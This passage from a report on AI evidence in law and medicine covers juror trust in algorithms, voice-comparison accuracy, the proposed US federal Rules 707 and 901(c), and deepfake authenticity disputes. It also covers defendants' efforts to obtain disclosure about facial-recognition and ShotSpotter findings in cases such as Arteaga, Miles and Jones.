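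Participants felt they understood the algorithm less well than the examiner's method, but this did not noticeably reduce their trust. The algorithm never contradicted the examiner or made a mistake in the experiment, so the results cannot show whether jurors would recognise an unreliable one. Rogers and Vanderplas suggest including error rates and examples of wrongful convictions in future experiments, which would give jurors a reason to doubt the evidence.

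In September 2023, researchers on the TRUE project at Swansea University recorded a fictional criminal trial that included a real video of an airstrike in Yemen, showed the recording to mock jurors and analysed their deliberations. Jenkins, Lamers James and Hausknecht report in *Assessing the Impact of Deepfakes on Trust in Evidence* that the jurors generally accepted the video as authentic because they trusted the expert witness. The jurors talked little about deepfakes and mostly discussed whether the evidence proved guilt. They hesitated to rely on the video because the person who made it could not testify.

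Their concern about the missing witness was sensible, but the expert was right that the video was real. The exercise shows that jurors may follow an expert on authenticity, but not whether they would notice if the expert had relied on a poor detector.

### Whether a judge should trust her own ear

Judges and jurors often compare voices themselves. In the English case *R v Flynn* (2008), phonetics experts said the recordings were too poor for them to compare the voices. The Court of Appeal still suggested that jurors could do so, with guidance from the judge.

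Basu and colleagues tested how well lay people do this. They asked 169 people to listen to 61 pairs of 15-second recordings of Australian men and judge whether the voices were more likely to sound as they did if they came from one man or from two, and by how much. The listeners were Australian, North American or Spanish-speaking. Every listener did worse than E3FS3. The best had a Cllr of 0.51, compared with 0.42 for the system, and 104 of the 169 scored 1 or higher, which is no better than answering "equally likely" every time.

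Cllr may be a harsh test for people who have never had to express a belief as a likelihood ratio. One listener, for example, judged 72% of the pairs correctly but had a Cllr of 0.84. But the system was also more accurate than every listener, with 87% of its answers correct.

The listeners also judged their own ability poorly. Australians tended to overestimate how well they would do with their own accent, while some of the others greatly underestimated themselves. Feedback may not reduce overconfidence without causing other problems. In a deepfake experiment that Jenkins and colleagues describe, feedback did not improve accuracy and made people more suspicious of later videos.

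A judge who combines the system's answer with her own impression may do no better than the system alone. Basu and colleagues had another 57 North Americans listen to each pair and also gave them the system's likelihood ratio. They did much better than people who only listened, but none had a lower Cllr than the system. The lowest Cllr among them, 0.43, came from someone who stayed close to the system's figures. On the simpler measure, one person equalled the system and another beat it, at 89%.

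The case against juries is less clear. Bali and colleagues asked 23 groups of five to 12 people to discuss 12 pairs of recordings and agree on an answer for each. Eighteen groups had a worse Cllr than the system. But when the researchers scored answers only as right or wrong, the system did better than 13 groups with "equally likely" counted as an error, and better than ten with those answers excluded. The groups tended to give cautious figures, which raised their Cllr even when they chose the right side.

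Bali and colleagues prefer Cllr because a hesitant answer should affect a verdict less than a confident one. That is a good reason when a jury's doubts make it decide more cautiously, but the experiment did not ask for verdicts. The small test also overrepresented pairs on which the system did badly. Overall, the results strongly favour the system over a single judge but only moderately favour it over a jury.

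The researchers' advice that courts should rely exclusively on validated systems also calls for some caution, because the laboratory that developed E3FS3 took part in the experiments and two members of the team have worked for a forensic consulting company. Tests by people with no stake in the system would strengthen the results, though these ties do not invalidate them.

A judge also cannot correct her own hearing by always leaning one way, because listeners are not always biased in the same direction. More than 90% of Basu's listeners leaned towards "different speakers" compared with the system. In *Listeners are biased towards voices of young speakers and female speakers*, people leaned towards "same speaker" for pairs of young voices or pairs of women's voices. *Talker identification under adverse auditory conditions* reports that noise and changes of channel or language significantly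 impaired recognition, although it tested only four women's voices. Practice with the target speaker's voice sometimes produced small gains.

For an unfamiliar voice, a judge should therefore trust a system tested on similar recordings more than her own ear. Without such a test, she has no good reason to trust either. She can still listen for what the likelihood ratio does not cover, such as what the speaker said or whether the extract contains a second voice.

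The comparison also considers only two explanations, that the same man speaks in both recordings or that two different men do. If someone cloned the defendant's voice, the system might report strong support for "same speaker" because the clone closely imitates him. Even a likelihood ratio that is well calibrated for human voices could therefore mislead the court, which would need separate evidence that a person spoke the words.

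## What courts require before admitting an AI finding

Courts face two separate questions about AI. The first is whether output that both sides agree came from a machine, such as a face match, is reliable enough for a jury to hear. The second is whether a photograph, recording or video is genuine when one side calls it fake. These questions are separate because an accurate voice-comparison system can still match a defendant to a clone of his own voice. In US federal courts, a party has to prove much more to show a jury an expert's AI analysis than to show it a disputed video.

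On both questions, the judge decides only whether the jury may consider the evidence. The jury can still reject it.

### Rule 702 and output without an expert

Federal Rule of Evidence 702 governs expert testimony. The party offering an expert must show the judge that four things are more likely than not:

1. The expert's knowledge will help the jury.
2. The testimony rests on sufficient facts or data.
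3. It comes from reliable principles and methods.
4. The expert has applied them reliably to the case.

An expert who relies on AI has to meet the same test. If a forensic examiner uses a deepfake detector, the other side can ask which videos its developers tested it on and whether those videos resembled the one in dispute. The "more likely than not" standard applies to whether the method is sound, so a judge who admits the detector's output has not found that the video is probably fake.

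But AI output can also reach a jury without an expert witness. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), by Jesse Furman, the federal judge who chairs the committee that drafts changes to the rules, describes two ways this can happen. Someone who ran a facial-recognition search can testify to the result after merely "pressing the button", without knowing how the system works. A party can also submit the output with a Rule 902(13) certificate, which attests that a computer record is authentic but not that it is reliable. Rule 702 does not clearly apply in either situation.

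Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, writes that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was the perpetrator. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) reproduces the abstract of his article.

### Proposed Rule 707

The committee responded with a new Rule 707. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* quotes the published text, which covered "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert and that would be subject to Rule 702 if a witness testified to it. The judge could admit such evidence only if it met Rule 702's four requirements. The rule exempted simple scientific instruments.

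The committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the draft, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The public could comment from 15 August 2025 to 16 February 2026. The draft drew more than 70 written comments, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

Some commenters thought the proposed rule addressed a problem that did not yet exist. Others, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association, replied that parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. Most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. The American Association for Justice, for example, feared that the rule would cover location data and surveillance footage that courts routinely admit. Some also worried that only wealthy litigants could afford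 the necessary experts.

Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) made the opposite complaint, that the proposed rule would encourage unreliable evidence. The worry is reasonable because the rule's opening condition includes the words "without an expert", which a party might read as permission not to call one.

On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the rule. It had a redraft that met several of these objections, but it chose to consult technology specialists before publishing anything again. The redraft makes three main changes:

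- **Scope.** It covers "artificial intelligence" instead of "machine-generated" evidence.
- **Experts.** The party offering the output must ordinarily provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In "exceptional circumstances", the judge may rely on other proof.
- **Notice.** That party must warn the other side early enough to give it a fair opportunity to respond.

The expert may be needed only for the judge's decision. Once the judge has admitted the output, the party offering it could present it to the jury without the expert, and the other side would have nobody to cross-examine. In its draft note, the committee suggests that judges tell jurors not to assume evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it. The experiments on written explanations and heatmaps give little reason to think such a warning will be enough. Requiring the expert to testify at trial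 as well would be safer but would cost more.

The change of scope may not have narrowed the rule much. The redraft uses a 2020 statute's definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system, such as a phone's navigation app, that can make "predictions, recommendations or decisions" for objectives set by people.

Bellin proposes treating statements by AI as hearsay instead. Witnesses generally cannot repeat what another person told them outside court, and he would apply the same restriction to what an AI "told" them. Furman's committee considers hearsay law a poor fit because its usual remedy is to cross-examine the speaker, which is impossible with software. Bellin replies that hearsay law also has developed exceptions for sorting statements that courts should admit from those they should exclude. Some of those exceptions suit AI poorly, however. Courts admit routine business records partly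 because people who keep records every day have reasons to keep them accurately, but a poor detector can produce wrong results every day for years.

### Systems that nobody can explain

Most of the detectors in the earlier sections are neural networks. Developers can describe how they trained a network, but usually cannot say why it gave a particular mammogram a score of 10. Under the committee's draft note to Rule 707, if nobody can explain the process, the judge should in most cases find that the party has not shown it to be reliable.

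The note also provides an exception to this if the party shows how developers trained the system and establishes, "for example through validation studies", that it has a low rate of error. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (December 2025) included the same exception, but the May 2026 version adds that the party must make this showing "through an expert". Elsewhere, the new note allows convincing validation tests to replace an expert in exceptional circumstances, but for an unexplainable system it appears to require both.

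The exception is better than the general rule because a validation study measures how often the system is wrong, which is closer to what the judge needs to know. An explanation that satisfies a judge may not reflect what the network did, and the radiologists and lay people in earlier experiments followed plausible explanations of wrong answers. If courts insisted on explanations, developers might supply fluent ones, and courts could favor a less accurate system with a persuasive explanation over a more accurate one without any.

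The case for the committee's caution is that validation results often fail to carry over to new conditions. Someone who understands why a system works has some basis for predicting when it will fail. Without that understanding, the judge depends entirely on how closely the test resembled the case. The draft note reflects this concern, and it suggests that judges consider:

- whether the training data represent the population involved in the case
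- whether the tests were done in similar circumstances
- what records the system keeps, and whether someone can reproduce or audit the output
- whether people independent of the developer have evaluated it, and whether they and the opponent have access to it
- whether the opponent has received enough information about how it works.

A judge can apply most of this list without understanding neural networks. For example, she could have used it to reject the Florida study's video detectors, which had never been trained on videos like the ones they analyzed.

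"A low rate of error" is too vague a standard on its own. Suppose police search a database of a million faces with a system that wrongly matches an innocent person once in 100,000 comparisons. They should expect about ten innocent matches. Even if the culprit is in the database and the system finds him, he is one of about 11 people matched, so a match alone gives each of them roughly a 9% chance of being the culprit. A judge who did not ask how many faces the police had searched could badly misread the system's 0.001% error rate.

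### AI-enhanced video in *State v. Puloka*

In *State v. Puloka*, a Washington State court had to decide whether to admit a video enhanced with software meant to show what people cannot see in the original. Joshua Puloka was charged with killing three people outside a bar near Seattle in 2021, and he claimed self-defence. A bystander had filmed the shooting on a phone. Puloka's lawyers wanted to show the jury a version that a video editor had sharpened with AI software from Topaz Labs.

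Such software enlarges an image by predicting what a more detailed one would look like, using patterns it learned from other videos. If it makes a frame four times as wide and four times as high, the result has 16 times as many pixels, so at least 15 of every 16 hold values the camera never recorded. A dark smudge near someone's hand may gain the crisp outline of a gun, or a gun may lose its outline, because objects in the training videos looked that way.

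In March 2024 the trial judge, Leroy McCullough, excluded the enhanced version. Washington courts use the *Frye* test for new scientific methods, which asks whether the relevant scientific community generally accepts them. The defence's expert worked in video production, where people commonly use such tools. The judge decided that the relevant community was forensic video analysts, who had not accepted them. The expert also could not say which videos the developers had used to train the software.

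The judge's second reason, according to Quinn Emanuel's *Adapting the Rules of Evidence for the Age of AI* (2025), was his concern that the enhanced depiction of the events would capture the jury's attention. Experiments with magnified deepfakes by Fosco and colleagues suggest he was right to worry, since people believed an altered picture more readily than a text label. A juror who had watched a sharp version of the shooting would find it hard to admit that the blurred one showed very little.

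Under the state *Frye* test, a judge mainly has to find out what specialists think, which suits one who cannot assess the software herself. The result then depends on which specialists she asks. If McCullough had chosen video producers, he might have found general acceptance of a tool that nobody had tested for accuracy. Under federal Rule 702, a judge has to examine the method's reliability directly, and a lack of acceptance counts against the method but doesn't rule it out. The Topaz enhancement would probably have failed the federal test too, because the defence had no study showing how often the added detail was correct.

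Neither proposed federal rule would have changed much in Puloka's case. Rule 707 would not have applied because his lawyers had an expert, and the other rule would have made little difference because nobody disputed that AI had altered the video.

The ruling is a trial court's decision and does not bind other judges. Quinn Emanuel discusses it alongside the 2021 trial of Kyle Rittenhouse in Wisconsin, where the judge doubted whether even the ordinary zoom on a tablet left a video unaltered, and concludes that courts are improvising. Ordinary zoom is the less serious problem, because it fills gaps by blending neighbouring pixels, which smooths the image but seldom adds an object such as a gun.

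### Computer evidence in England and Wales

In English criminal courts, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required a party relying on a computer record to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that section in 1999, and the courts went back to an older presumption that a machine was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it was not.

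The Post Office's prosecutions of its branch managers showed the danger of presuming that a computer was working correctly. The Post Office relied on records from Horizon, its accounting software, to convict hundreds of people of theft and false accounting. Horizon had faults that could create shortfalls where no money was missing, and the defendants could not easily prove it. Parliament quashed most of the convictions in 2024. The presumption still applied in January 2025, when the Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on whether to change it.

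The presumption also suits AI detections poorly because it concerns whether a computer was working properly. A face-matching program can work as its developers intended and still name the wrong person, because errors are a normal part of its operation. To challenge the match, a defendant needs evidence of how often the program errs on similar images, which would not show a malfunction.

When an expert interprets the output, English judges examine reliability. The Criminal Practice Directions, which guide the criminal courts, invite them to consider the data and methods behind the expert's opinion. Output can therefore receive less scrutiny when no qualified person interprets it, a gap much like the one Rule 707 was meant to close. But Rule 707 would require the party offering the output to prove that it is reliable, while the English presumption leaves the other side to raise a doubt.

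### Proving that a recording is genuine

Under Rule 901(a), a party that offers a video in a US federal court needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the video is what the party claims, not proof that it is genuine. One witness who says "that is what happened" is usually enough. This standard made sense when convincing fakes were rare and expensive, but a witness can now honestly vouch for a fake, especially a cloned voice that she mistakes for her brother's.

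The committee has drafted an addition, Rule 901(c), for items that someone claims generative AI has fabricated "in whole or in part". It would work in two steps:

| | Who has the burden | What they must show | How strongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 901(a), now | The party offering the item | It is genuine | Enough for a reasonable jury to find so |
| Draft 901(c), first step | The challenger | Generative AI fabricated it | Enough for a reasonable jury to find so |
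| Draft 901(c), second step | The party offering the item | It is genuine | The judge must find it more likely than not |

One sentence in Furman's report places the second burden on the "opponent", meaning the challenger. This is evidently a slip, because the draft rule, the committee's note and the agenda for the May meeting of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) all place it on the party offering the item.

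Suppose an employee offers a recording of her manager threatening to dismiss her for complaining, and he says that someone cloned his voice. If he gives no evidence for this, the judge does not investigate and the ordinary rule applies. If he produces records showing that he was on a flight at the time, the employee has to persuade the judge that the recording is probably genuine. Her testimony that she recognises his voice will not ordinarily be enough, so she may need the original file or a colleague who heard the conversation. If she succeeds, the jury hears the recording, and the manager can still argue that it is fake.

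The minutes of the May meeting mention two decisions that the draft would have changed. A New York appeal court excluded a video as an insufficiently authenticated deepfake, and a dissenting judge objected that the court was making parties disprove forgery in every case. Under the draft, a party would have to do so only after the challenger had produced evidence. A court in the Eastern District of Virginia accepted a witness's testimony as sufficient despite a credible deepfake challenge, but the draft would have required more than that testimony.

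### How high the first step should be

How well the draft works depends mostly on what a challenger must produce at the first step, and the text leaves this unclear. The committee wants to stop people from triggering an inquiry with a "broad claim" of forgery. But if the manager denies under oath that he said those words, a reasonable jury could believe him. His denial might therefore be enough on its own, which would let almost anyone willing to testify pass the first step.

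Judges are generally not bound by the rules of evidence when they decide whether to admit something, so a party challenging a video might be able to use a detector's score that the jury would never be allowed to hear. With a detector like the one in the Florida study that called most real clips fake, the challenger could usually get a genuine video flagged. Judges could prevent this by requiring error rates on similar recordings before giving a score any weight.

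If judges require too much evidence at the first step of a challenge, they will shut out people harmed by a good forgery. A well-made fake may leave no trace in the file, and not everyone has an alibi. The person in the recording may know it is false but have no evidence except his word.

The draft is also limited to generative AI. At the committee's May meeting, one member asked why other methods of fabrication should be left out. Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts the rules as its reporter, answered that other fakes are much easier to detect. That may be true on average, but the limit creates an odd preliminary dispute, because the challenger has to show both that a video is fake and what kind of software made it. The plaintiffs in *Mendones* raised a similar issue when they complained that the judge had not proved AI was responsible. In May the committee hoped that specialists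 at its autumn meeting would advise it on whether the rule should cover all AI.

### When someone calls real evidence fake

The more people know about deepfakes, the easier it is to dismiss a genuine recording as fake. Legal writers call this advantage the *liar's dividend*. It requires no technology, and it works best on evidence that jurors cannot check for themselves.

The first step of draft Rule 901(c) is partly a defence against unfounded claims that evidence is fake. The committee argues in its note that existing rules can deal with the broader suggestion that no video can be believed. Judges can exclude evidence that would mainly confuse the jury, as a trial court did in *United States v. Peterson* when a defendant wanted to show how easily text messages can be faked. An appeal court upheld that decision in 2019 because the defendant had not connected the demonstration to the messages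 in his case. Judges can also control what lawyers say. In *Lee v. City of Troy*, a New York federal court set aside a judgment for the defendant after defence counsel called the plaintiff's videos "manufactured" without basis.

Canadian courts have faced this tactic too. According to Blakes' *When The Evidence Is The Suspect* (2026), the accused in *R. v. Flett* argued that Snapchat videos showing a handgun were deepfakes, and that the court should exclude them unless the prosecution proved them real. The court found that this argument merely raised the "spectre of AI". It also considered testimony that the accused, when arrested, had looked like the person in the videos.

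The strength of that testimony depends on what matched. A deepfake is made to reproduce someone's face, so a matching face proves little. A matching haircut, injury or jacket is better evidence if a forger would not have known about it.

The Canadian Judicial Council has published guidance for judges on digital evidence, which is not binding and makes no new law. Lee (2026) explains in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* that the council advises judges to decide a claim of forgery on the rest of the evidence. They should not accept the claim merely because the technology exists, or dismiss it without considering it. Lee, a criminal defence lawyer, gives the example of *R. v. Medow*, in which an Ontario court accepted that deepfakes were improving but rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police body-camera footage.

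This is sound advice for a judge who cannot see or hear the difference, because it directs her to evidence she can assess. But following it takes time. Blakes notes that the judge in *Mendones* had "lingering suspicions" about many other exhibits but lacked the time, funding and technical expertise to have them all examined. She could end the case because of the fakes she had already identified, an option that a judge with only suspicions would not have had.

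Ontario may go further in civil cases. Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026) reports that a rules committee has sent the province's attorney general a proposal that would have parties disclose which AI systems they used, what prompts they entered and how the systems were trained. Under the 2025 consultation draft, if a party successfully challenged an item's authenticity, the item would be inadmissible unless the party offering it showed that its value as evidence outweighed the prejudice it might cause. This test is looser than the American draft's because a judge could apply it without deciding whether the item was genuine. The final text was still pending in November 2026.

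### Whether the US should act now

The main argument for waiting is that few judges have faced the problem. In a Federal Judicial Center survey released in March 2026, only 15 of 931 judges (1.6%) reported a deepfake challenge. Esquire Solutions' *Federal Judges Set Bar for Deepfake Evidence Challenges* adds that a bare claim of "deepfake" would not succeed with most of the judges surveyed. If so, they already apply something like the draft's first step. Tech Policy Press' *The Ongoing Fight to Keep Evidence Intact in the Face of AI* also argued that existing authenticity checks were sufficient and that the predicted "tsunami" of fakes had not arrived.

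The survey gives a good estimate of how often judges have to decide whether an item is a deepfake, which a rule would help them do, but a poor estimate of how much forged evidence reaches the courts. According to *OpenAI y Meta Advierten al Poder Judicial de EUA Sobre el Riesgo*, a report by the Mexican news broadcaster N+, the 15 judges had handled cases in which a litigant challenged an item as a deepfake. That count would leave out any fake that nobody suspected, and it doesn't show how many of the challenged items were fake.

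Other objections concern the draft itself. The Justice Department told the committee that prosecutors and judges had dealt with edited photographs for years under the existing rules. It also predicted that judges, reluctant to make criminal defendants reveal their strategy, would routinely excuse them from giving notice of a deepfake claim. One committee member pointed out that knowingly offering a fake is a crime, which deters many people. She also worried that a defendant could surprise the prosecution at trial with a fake video of a cooperating witness. Capra replied that the draft would give prosecutors more protection there than they have now. He was right about the standard of proof, but a prosecutor who first saw the video in the courtroom would have little time to find evidence against it.

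Those who want to act now point to how slowly federal rules change. The committee has compromised by refining Rule 901(c) and holding it in reserve. UIC Law Library's *A Deepfake Evidentiary Rule (Just in Case)* describes this as a way to allow rapid implementation if problems arise, but at the pace of recent amendments, judges would wait more than two years after the committee decided that they needed the rule. The committee recommended final approval of an unrelated amendment, to Rule 801, in May 2025, and it was due to take effect 19 months later, on 1 December 2026. Rule 901(c) has not yet gone out for public comment, which took six months for Rule 707.

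The specialists met the committee in Boston on 15 October 2026. Shira Anderson, a policy adviser at OpenAI, said that AI images kept improving and that she did not think there would be a scientific way to detect them in the future. Devin Norder of Meta said that people could no longer tell the newest models' output from authentic media, and that this output cost almost nothing to make. Furman replied that the courts still had not seen many such cases.

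If Anderson's prediction is correct, it would weaken both the draft rule and the case for waiting. A challenger could no longer pass the first step by finding a flaw in the file, so the outcome would depend on witnesses, original devices and other outside evidence. Both companies make image generators and know them well, but a forecast that detection will fail is hard to test, and detectors still work well on some kinds of fake.

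Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that panellists discussing Rule 707 had trouble separating AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software. It describes the committee as apparently split over deepfakes and reports no vote on either draft. By 3 November, Overley wrote in *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project. For now, no rule clearly requires proof that a face match is reliable when the witness presenting it in federal court only ran the software. The judge can still ask for that proof before deciding whether the match would help or mislead the jury.

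## How a person can contest an AI finding

Rules on admitting evidence apply only when someone offers the AI finding in court. A face match can put a person in jail without ever becoming evidence, because police may use it to find a suspect and then rely on witnesses who pick out his photograph. Someone who wants to challenge such a finding usually has to:

1. find out that someone used AI
2. obtain the output and the settings that produced it
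3. learn how often the system is wrong in similar cases
4. rerun the system or have it tested independently
5. find an expert who can interpret the results
6. get someone with authority to decide again.

People who can see the mistake can skip most of this process. For example, a motorist fined for someone else's car can point to the number plate in the photograph.

### Finding out that someone used AI

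Neither the witness nor the suspect can tell from a photo array that software chose one of the pictures. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), facial-recognition errors have led to at least eight wrongful arrests in the United States. That figure includes only known errors, and a suspect who never learns of the facial-recognition search is unlikely to expose one.

Official paperwork may not tell a person that an AI finding was used against them. In 2020 Chicago police charged Michael Williams with shooting a neighbour. WTTW News' *A Chicago Man Was Charged With Murder Based on a ShotSpotter Alert* reports that the police relied on ShotSpotter, a network of microphones that detects gunfire. SoundThinking (2026), the company that runs ShotSpotter, says the arrest report never mentioned the system, as part of its argument that the alert did not cause the arrest. If WTTW's account is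 right, Williams could have read the whole report without learning that he needed to challenge the alert.

The redraft of federal Rule 707 would require notice only of AI output that a party offers as evidence, so it would not cover a face search that police used as a lead.

### The face search in *State v. Arteaga*

According to the New Jersey Appellate Division's *State of New Jersey v. Francisco Arteaga* (2023), a man robbed a shop in West New York, New Jersey, in November 2019. A state investigator ran a face search on an image from the surveillance footage, found no match and offered to try again with a better picture. Detectives instead sent the footage to New York City police, where a detective chose a still, searched a database and named Arteaga as a "possible match". Two shop employees, the robbery victim and a woman who thought she remembered the robber from an earlier visit, then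 picked his photograph from separate arrays.

The two witnesses were not fully independent of the software. A face search selects people who resemble the person on camera, so an innocent man it selects is likely to look familiar to a witness too. The court also said that if the match is wrong, the array does not contain the robber, and the witness has no right answer to choose.

Arteaga's lawyers asked for 13 items, which covered:

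- **The software:** its name and version, source code, facial measurements, error rates and results in government tests.
- **The search:** the original and edited images, the matched photograph with its score, the meaning of the scores and the ranked list of candidates.
- **The database and the analyst:** how police built and maintained the database, the analyst's report, and the analyst's training.

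Prosecutors supplied only the matched photograph, its score and the candidate lists. The trial judge denied the request for the other 11 items. She reasoned that New York police were outside the prosecutors' control and that the search had merely produced a picture for witnesses to consider.

On 7 June 2023 the appeal court ordered prosecutors to supply all 11. It treated the New York police as part of the prosecution team and rejected the suggestion that Arteaga should subpoena the information himself. The trial judge could protect any trade secrets with a confidentiality order. The appeal court did not exclude the witnesses' identifications.

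The victory did Arteaga little good. New Jersey Monitor's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency* (2024) reports that prosecutors said they could not provide the details, largely because the search had taken place in another state, an argument they had not made to the appeal court. By then Arteaga had spent nearly four years in jail awaiting trial, and he pleaded guilty so he could go home to his children. His plea is therefore weak evidence that the match was right. The state public defender's office said prosecutors in other cases were still withholding such information and telling defence lawyers to subpoena it.

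### What *State v. Miles* changed

Three years later, the New Jersey Supreme Court narrowed the right in *State v. Tybear Miles* (2026). Police investigating a killing in Jersey City had run face searches on the Instagram photograph of a man whom an informant knew as "Fat Daddy". Miles came eighth out of ten on one list of results, while pictures of him took the top five places on the other. No witness had identified him as the gunman.

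The word "match" can be misleading when applied to these lists. Michael King, a biometrics expert who filed a brief in the case, explained that the systems find similarities, and that police may set a low threshold so that the list is always full. Ten candidates could then appear even if the right man was not in the database.

On 24 June 2026 the court refused to treat Arteaga's 13 items as a checklist for every case. Prosecutors had to identify the software, the database and its operator, provide key performance figures, and show how they had used the system. They did not have to hand over source code or other proprietary information unless Miles later showed a "particularized need" for it.

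EPIC's *New Jersey Court Rules State Must Disclose Facial Recognition Use* (2026), a statement by a privacy group that filed a brief in the case, describes the ruling as requiring disclosure of any use of the technology. The decision is narrower, because Miles already knew about the search and the court said only that this basic information would be the minimum in most cases.

When a defendant requests proprietary information, judges consider how far expert testimony supports the request, but an expert may need the information before she can say what it would reveal. In Miles's case, the court found no basis comparable to the detailed declaration from Arteaga's expert, and Miles's lawyer admitted that he did not know whether the source code would help.

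It might not have helped much, because a face-recognition network's behaviour depends mostly on numbers it learned in training, which nobody can interpret just by reading them. An expert would usually learn more by running the same version of the network on pictures of known people, taken in similar light and at similar resolution. The *Miles* ruling does not specifically provide for such a test.

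### Error rates and operating limits in gunshot detection

When ShotSpotter's microphones pick up a bang, software estimates where it came from and whether it was gunfire. Human reviewers then decide whether to alert the police. A defendant can ask for the recording but may not be able to tell a gunshot from a firework by listening.

On 7 November 2021 an alert sent Chicago police to a street beside a park, where they stopped Merritt Jones's car. They found no gun but arrested him for drunk driving. His blood alcohol level was 0.296, far above the legal limit. If the alert was too unreliable to justify the stop, a judge could exclude the evidence that followed, including the blood alcohol reading.

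According to the Appellate Court of Illinois' *People v. Jones* (2023), his lawyers made 41 requests to the company, which supplied material for 22. The trial judge refused access to the software and algorithms but ordered the company to produce:

- the training and qualifications of the people who reviewed the sound, without their names
- records of sounds in Chicago that the company had reclassified over a six-month period
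- the latest calibration logs for the sensors involved
- studies of the system's performance in Chicago, or written confirmation that none existed
- the procedures reviewers followed.

The company refused. The judge held it in "friendly" contempt and fined it $50 so that it could appeal. On the same day as the Arteaga ruling, the appeal court upheld the order to produce the records and cancelled the contempt finding and the fine. The court did not decide whether ShotSpotter was reliable or whether the stop was lawful. It also limited its ruling to cases like this one, where the record indicated that the alert was the only reason for the stop. Chicago switched the system off in September 2024.

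Jones needed to know how many alerts were false, but the ACLU's *Commonwealth v. Foster Amicus Brief* (2024) argues that the company's accuracy claims concern missed gunshots. A system could detect almost every gunshot and still send police to hundreds of fireworks. Jones cited an inspector general's finding that about 9% of Chicago alerts led to evidence of a gun crime. The rest may include real gunshots, because someone can fire a gun and leave before police arrive, so the false-alarm rate remains unknown.

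Sometimes a system's stated limits are more useful than its error rate for contesting a finding. Chicago's contract included a warning that in most cases ShotSpotter could not be relied on to detect gunshots inside vehicles. Police nevertheless used an alert to support their theory that Williams had fired inside his car. Anyone who read the warning could see the conflict without understanding acoustics.

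SoundThinking says it told prosecutors about this limit. Prosecutors dropped the charges in July 2021, citing insufficient evidence, after Williams had spent nearly a year in jail. The city later agreed to pay him $500,000, without any finding that it was responsible. A person contesting a detection should therefore ask early for the maker's instructions and warnings.

### Rerunning the analysis and finding an expert

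In a Massachusetts murder case, the defence could not repeat ShotSpotter's gunshot analysis because the company would not reveal its method. *When Technology Testifies* (Mazzone, 2025) describes how ShotSpotter's automatic report placed five gunshots 200 to 300 yards from where police found the victim's body. After police asked for a more detailed report, an employee recalibrated the data by hand and placed the shots at the exact address. He had undocumented discussions with the police before he finished.

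The defendant, Lee Manuel Rios, could not test whether other reasonable settings would have placed the shots elsewhere. After his conviction, an electrical engineer reported that the company had disclosed too little for anyone to assess its calculations. The state's highest court upheld the conviction in 2025. It found that Rios's lawyer had already exposed the system's weaknesses in cross-examination and that the other evidence was overwhelming, including a witness's recording of Rios saying he shot the victim. The other evidence was a good reason to uphold the verdict, but the revised location remained unchecked.

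An expert without access to the system can point out what is missing, but that may not show that the finding is wrong. Rerunning the software may not reveal an error either, since a system that makes a mistake once will often repeat it with the same image and settings. The defendant also needs tests on similar cases with known answers, or independent evidence such as an alibi. Arteaga said a friend of his aunt had seen him in another town on the day of the robbery, but the friend died of COVID-19 before he could vouch for him.

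### Getting a new decision

A challenge is most likely to succeed when the AI finding is central to the case. In *People v. Hardy* (2021), a California appeal court overturned a weapons conviction in which a ShotSpotter recording was the strongest evidence that the gun was semi-automatic. The trial court had admitted the recording without evidence on matters such as the system's margin of error. Rios lost partly because prosecutors had strong evidence independent of the system.

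Defendants also need a remedy when prosecutors do not produce the information. In *Miles*, the New Jersey Supreme Court left the remedy to the trial judge. Another disclosure order would be useless if prosecutors said they had nothing more to disclose. A judge could instead exclude evidence from the search, which would give police a reason to obtain the information before using an outside agency's system.

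### Costs and trade secrets

Police and companies have reasonable objections to wide disclosure. The prosecutors in *Miles* argued that the face search was only an investigative tool and that they would not use it at trial. The state's police chiefs said it had played only a minimal role (NJSACOP, 2025). New Jersey's attorney general accepted that defendants should receive basic information about a search but wanted them to show a strong need before examining the system's inner workings. Disclosure takes staff time, and a company cannot undo the damage if a competitor learns its methods.

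A search that determines whom police investigate can be relevant even if prosecutors never mention it at trial. Courts can also limit the burden of disclosure. ShotSpotter told the Illinois court that producing its reviewers' procedures would mean assembling more than 25 years of documents, but the court replied that Jones had asked only for the procedures in force on the day of the alert. Confidentiality orders reduce the risk to trade secrets without removing it. Secrecy is harder to justify if nobody outside the company has validated the method, and *SoundThinking's Black-Box Gunshot Detection Method* (Max, 2023) criticizes ShotSpotter for lacking such validation.

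The objection to repeated testing is stronger, because much of the work will be wasted if 50 defendants hire experts to test the same version of a system. An independent laboratory could test each version once under a range of conditions and publish the results. Each defendant would then only need to show how his case differed from the tests. Someone in jail also needs fast disclosure more than complete disclosure. Arteaga might have gained more from receiving a few documents within weeks than from winning a right to 13 items after years of litigation.

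### What patients need to know

Patients usually want to find out whether a diagnosis is right, not prove that someone broke the law. Ploug and Holm (2020), in *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics*, argue that patients should be able to contest four aspects of an AI diagnosis. They list 13 pieces of information that this requires:

| What the patient can contest | What she needs to know |
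|---|---|
| Use of her data | The types of data used and where they came from |
| Bias | What data the system learned from, who labelled them and how anyone tested for bias |
| Performance | How accurate the system is, how anyone measured this, the key inputs behind the diagnosis, the alternatives and their probabilities, and what would lead to a new decision |
| Division of work | What the AI did, what health professionals did and who is responsible |

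Doctors would always have to tell a patient that they had used AI advice. They would not have to give every patient the rest of this information, but a patient could ask for it.

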